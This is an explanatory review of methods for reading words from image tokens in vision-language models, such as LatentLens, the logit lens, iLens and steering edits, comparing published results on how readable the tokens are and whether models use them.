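Nearest-word lookup returns "clock" with a moderate score. The logit lens returns "wise", because the output matrix is used to predict what comes next and "clock" can continue as "clockwise". LatentLens finds a nearly perfect match in a middle layer. Real models show similar patterns. For a patch of a church tower, Krojer and colleagues report that LatentLens gave accurate labels, such as "large tower with clocks", in all layers, while the logit lens gave some readable words in a late layer.

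### The comparison on fifteen models

Krojer and colleagues built nine models by pairing each of three language models (OLMo, Qwen2 and Llama 3) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the projector, using detailed captions. They also tested six existing models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The stored text vectors came from 2.99 million short descriptions in Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with captioned regions. The researchers stored at most 20 vectors per vocabulary entry from each of eight layers. Building this store took about 13 hours and 26 gigabytes for each language model. A random 1 per cent of it worked nearly as well, with 67 per cent of tokens readable in three of the models, compared with 72 per cent for the full store.

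The judge, GPT-5, received the photograph with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, plus the five best words from one method. A token counted as readable if at least one word named something in the box, described it more abstractly, or named something elsewhere in the photograph.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. They agreed with it in 84.4 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 51 per cent agreement.

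| Models | LatentLens | Nearest-word lookup | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15, average over layers | 68% | 32% | 24% |
| Nine trained pairs, range over layers | Mostly 60–85% | OLMo 34–62%, Llama 3 20–50%, Qwen2 under 20% | Under 25% in early layers, 60–80% in late layers with OLMo |
| Six existing models, averages | 33–86% | 11–35%, but 70% for Molmo-72B | 11–35% |

How well nearest-word lookup works depends heavily on the language model, so a low score may reflect that model's vocabulary more than the image tokens. LatentLens scores varied less than lookup scores among the nine trained pairs, but they varied a lot among the existing models. They averaged 86 per cent for Molmo-7B, between 55 and 62 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 33 to 35 per cent for the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

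### How lenient is the test?

The comparison favours LatentLens in two ways. First, its candidates come from descriptions of photographs, whereas a language model's vocabulary also contains computer code and word fragments. Even a wrong label from LatentLens is therefore likely to be a word such as "white" or "tree" that fits many images. Second, LatentLens can use the caption to restore a complete word, such as "belfry" from "b", "elf" and "ry", while the other methods return only a fragment.

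In one of the researchers' experiments with OLMo and CLIP, LatentLens made 12 per cent of tokens readable after 100 training steps, when the projector had seen 800 examples, and 71 per cent at the end of training. The choice of captions therefore can't account for most of the readable labels.

In the other experiment, they trained the projector only to answer whether an object was in the top or bottom half of the image. The judge still accepted 38 per cent of the tokens, but the accepted labels were the same few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". So a sizeable share of tokens can count as readable even when their labels reveal little about the patch. A useful control would show the judge labels from a different photograph and report how many it accepts.

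### An encoder trained without text

DINOv2's tokens were about as readable as those of CLIP and SigLIP, even though DINOv2 learned from images alone. The other two learned from captions, which might be expected to make their outputs easier to match with words. With LatentLens, 77 per cent of DINOv2's tokens were readable in the models with Llama 3, compared with 62 per cent of SigLIP's.

The link to words must therefore come from the projector, which was trained on captions in all nine models. The projector need not be complicated, since the share of readable tokens changed by only 0.2 percentage points when Krojer and colleagues replaced their three-layer projector with a single matrix. They ran that test with CLIP, so it is unclear whether a single matrix would be enough for DINOv2.

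The DINOv2 models wrote much worse captions, though, averaging 4.4 out of 10 against 6.8 for the models with CLIP or SigLIP. A token can have a correct label such as "dog" and still lack the details that a good caption needs.

Individual labels also depend partly on chance. When the researchers trained the same projector from a different random seed, almost the same share of tokens was readable, but only half of the tokens' five best matches stayed the same. The new labels still named similar things. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that many different projectors work about equally well.

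### Why input tokens resemble words from the middle layers

LatentLens searches all the stored layers at once, so it also shows which layer's text vectors an image token resembles most. For image tokens at the language model's input, most of the best matches came from layer 8 in the model with OLMo and SigLIP, and from layer 16 in the one with Qwen2 and SigLIP, rather than from the earliest layers, as one would expect. Krojer and colleagues call this jump the Mid-Layer Leap, and they also found it in all six existing models.

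The input embedding of "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers and one about money, and the language model's layers gradually add information from the preceding words. The researchers suggest that the image encoder has already added such context to an image token, so the token resembles a word's representation after some of these layers more than its input embedding. This would explain why nearest-word lookup often fails at the input.

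The store begins at layer 1, so the candidates did not include dictionary entries. However, the researchers had earlier compared those entries with the image tokens of the OLMo and CLIP model and found cosines of only about 0.07 to 0.15, much lower than those LatentLens gives.

In some models, a layer may instead match image tokens well, whatever they contain, because all its text vectors share a large common component. In the Qwen2 and SigLIP model, image tokens from every depth matched layer 16 best, which looks more like a property of that layer than of the tokens. The researchers found no systematic evidence that a few extreme coordinates dominated the cosines, but this does not rule out a common component spread over many coordinates.

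Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 from vector lengths. Word vectors get longer as they pass through the language model, and LLaVA-1.5's alive tokens (those whose content varies with the image) are about as long as text vectors in the middle layers. This evidence is independent of the cosines but weaker, because two vectors of the same length can point in different directions.

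For a more direct test, they retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that image tokens skip the first layers of the language model, and evaluated it on the same benchmarks they used when deleting tokens.

| Layer where image tokens enter | Average score | Finding described objects |
|---|---|---|
| Input, as usual | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| 5 | 53.3 | 56.8 |
| 6 | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| 8 | 51.9 | 52.7 |
| 10 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

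This model evidently needs little processing of its image tokens in the early layers. The result doesn't prove that the original tokens resembled text representations at layer 5, because retraining allowed the model to adapt to the new entry point.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, tested how much later layers change the tokens in PaliGemma, an 18-layer model. They copied vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured the shift in the model's predicted word probabilities by KL divergence (0 means no change). The average was 0.20 for image vectors and 34.23 for text vectors. They conclude that image vectors hardly change between these layers. The low image figure could also mean that the model had taken most of what it needed from the image tokens before layer 15, so that replacing them would make little difference however much they had changed.

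### When the logit lens shows the next word

The invented "clock" and "wise" example resembles a real case. For a patch containing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato". Both continue the word, as in "couches" and "couch potato", but neither appears in the image, so they would mislead a reader who took them as descriptions of it.

Common function words can also hide a patch's content. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the logit lens to layers 26–28 of a language model and found that many patches had labels such as a comma, "a" or "in". Removing a component that text vectors share changed the labels to words that fitted the patches, such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

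Krojer and colleagues tried the Tuned Lens, which applies a learned correction to each layer's vectors before the output matrix, but it did not solve the problem. It raised the share of readable tokens in one of four models, by 1.8 percentage points, and lowered it in the other three. The Tuned Lens learns to reproduce the model's final output at each position, so it may strengthen the tendency to show a next word.

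### Hubs and the November 2026 correction

Every method here returns the best candidates even if none of them fits. In LLaVA-1.5, Fan and colleagues found that sink tokens from the image encoder are closest to the fragment "igh", and those that become sinks in the language model are closest to "jav". These labels can help find the same kinds of token in other images, but they don't describe anything in the images.

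Hubs cause a similar problem for LatentLens. In some models, a few stored text vectors were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the image showed. In a made-up two-dimensional example, the token for a cat patch is (10, 1) and the token for a dog patch is (10, −1). The store contains "cat" at (1, 2), "dog" at (1, −2) and an unrelated word at (4, 0). Each token has a cosine similarity of 0.53 with its correct word but 0.995 with the unrelated word, so both patches get the same wrong label.

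Both image tokens have the same large first coordinate, so it doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs. If we subtract the average image token, (10, 0), the two tokens become (0, 1) and (0, −1). Subtracting the average text vector, (2, 0), changes "cat" to (−1, 2) and the unrelated word to (2, 0). The cat token now has a cosine of 0.89 with "cat" and 0 with the unrelated word.

In an update from November 2026, Krojer and colleagues report a correction of this kind. They rescale each coordinate $k$ as

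$$z_k = \frac{h_k - m_k}{s_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the coordinate's mean and $s_k$ its standard deviation. They calculate these separately for image tokens and text vectors, using inputs that are not part of the test. The division prevents a few coordinates with large variation from dominating the cosine.

They applied the correction to LLaVA-NeXT-34B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Qwen2-VL-7B, the three existing models with the largest drops in some layers. It removed the hubs, and roughly 50 to 80 per cent of tokens were then readable in every layer, so the larger models' low scores were mostly caused by the comparison method. The correction also changes what a match indicates, as subtracting the means does in a contrastive model. A match now indicates that an image token differs from the average image token in the same way that a word differs from the average text vector. The layer comparison should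 be repeated with rescaled vectors, since a hub in one layer could make that layer seem to match best.

### Labels per token and labels per image

Fan and colleagues report that nearest-word lookup consistently finds the correct object labels in LLaVA-1.5 and three other models, even in early layers. The same method scored low in the comparison above, but the two studies counted different things.

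Fan and colleagues counted an object as found if its exact label was among the five words nearest to any one token in the image. Of the tokens inside the object's bounding box, about 2 per cent had the right label at the input, rising to about 10 per cent after layer 7.

A low rate of correct labels per token can still produce a high rate per image. If each token had an independent 2 per cent chance of showing the right label, at least one token in an object covering 50 tokens would show it 64 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent per token, the figure would be over 99 per cent. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real figures would be lower.

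Some matches also occur by chance. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so taking five words for each gives 2,880 words per image. If these were drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 32,000 entries, a given label would appear among the words for about 9 per cent of images.

The judge in the LatentLens study assessed one token at a time but accepted any related word. "Wheel" for a patch of a car would count as readable there but fail Fan and colleagues' test, which requires "car". The average of 32 per cent for nearest-word lookup is therefore compatible with 2 to 10 per cent for exact object labels. So nearest-word lookup can help to list the objects in a photograph but is unreliable for labelling a particular patch.

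### Decoders that use more of the model

Newer methods find words in image tokens by using more of the language model's components. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, began with the attention heads that a model needs to read printed text. They found that these heads also produce words for patches without text, such as "feathers" for a bird's wing. They combined the heads' weights into one matrix $L$ and applied the logit lens to $Lh$ instead of $h$.

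This "verbalization lens" produced readable words from layer 0, where the ordinary logit lens mostly returned noise. It was about as good as LatentLens in three models and 40.5 percentage points better in LLaVA-NeXT-34B. That comparison predates the rescaling, which greatly improved LatentLens on this model, so the difference may be much smaller.

*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) passes a single image token through the remaining layers while blocking information from all other tokens, then reads the output as usual. The paper compares this with several methods, including Patchscopes, which inserts the token's vector into a different prompt and lets the model continue. The table shows how often the right word was among the ten best for at least one of an object's tokens, averaged over all layers and five tests of objects, colours, shapes, attributes and relations.

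| Model | Nearest-word lookup | Logit lens | Patchscopes | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.1% | 21.1% | 25.1% | 54.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 10.3% | 33.2% | 43.5% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.1% | 22.9% | 31.6% | 56.7% |
| Show-o2-7B | 26.5% | 15.8% | 54.4% | 79.0% |

These results suggest that simple lookups miss a lot of information, even in recent models. But iLens finds what the model's later layers can compute from a token in isolation. In normal use, the token also exchanges information with other tokens, and the model may never carry out that computation.

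### Does the model use what the label names?

Krojer and colleagues say they have not established whether their labels affect a model's behaviour. They tried deleting readable and unreadable tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but considered the results too preliminary to report.

Other work shows that models often fail to use information that can be read from their image tokens. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to questions about an object's colour, material or shape, such as calling a red traffic light green. They used the logit lens to rank the right word against its alternatives in each layer, then trained a classifier on these rankings to detect whether the image tokens contained evidence for the right answer.

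The classifier detected this evidence in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Because the classifier can be wrong, the researchers also checked how often it still reported evidence when they made the object harder to see, and used this to calculate lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 per cent. Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the classifier had detected evidence as when it had not, which supports the view that the information was present but unused.

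Conversely, a model can give an answer that the patch's labels don't suggest. Fan and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 an image with a small "9" that fitted into one patch. Nearest-word lookup found no word related to green for that patch in any layer, but the model answered that the digit was green. It still answered green after they recoloured the digit blue. The answer changed only when they changed the surrounding background, so the colour in its answer came from other patches.

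Causal tests change the tokens and observe how the model's answer changes. In LLaVA-1.5, Neo and colleagues replaced a small object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576 tokens, with an average image token. In 72 per cent of cases, the model's description no longer mentioned the object. Replacing similar numbers of random tokens had less effect. This shows that the model relies on tokens at the object's location. However, the researchers chose the tokens by position, so the test doesn't show that the model relies on the content of a particular label.

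Editing the direction associated with a word is a closer test of the label itself. Feucht and colleagues used their matrix to find a direction $v$ for each word in Qwen3-VL models. To replace an ant with an iPod, they changed every image token to

$$h' = h - \lambda\, v_{\text{ant}} + \alpha\lambda\, v_{\text{iPod}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{h \cdot v_{\text{ant}}}{\|v_{\text{ant}}\|^2}$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how much of the "ant" direction a token contains, so tokens without it hardly change. The model then described a reddish-brown iPod on a green plant stem, keeping the ant's colour and surroundings. In another image, it described a tractor as a revolver modified to look like a car.

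These edits show that the directions can control what the model describes. The edits worked best when $\alpha$ was greater than 1, and the ant example used 4, so the new direction was stronger than the one it replaced. An edit that strong could make the model output "iPod" even if it normally identifies objects in some other way.

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether an edit has a realistic strength by dividing its effect on the model's score for a word by the effect of having the concept in the image. If a real object raises the score by 5 and the edit raises it by 4.4, the ratio is 0.88, which is also the highest value reported for abstract concepts across six models. Larger models generally came closer to 1. A ratio near 1 means that the edit's strength is realistic, but two different processes can still have effects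 of the same size.

Even a well-matched word is not interchangeable with an image token. In PaliGemma, Shanbhag and colleagues took meaningful words from each caption, found the most similar image token for each, and replaced that token with the word's own vector. The model's attention to those positions then increased. They attribute this to the word's vector containing less information at the input, so the model has to process it more. But the replacement also changed the vector's length and direction, and either change could affect attention.
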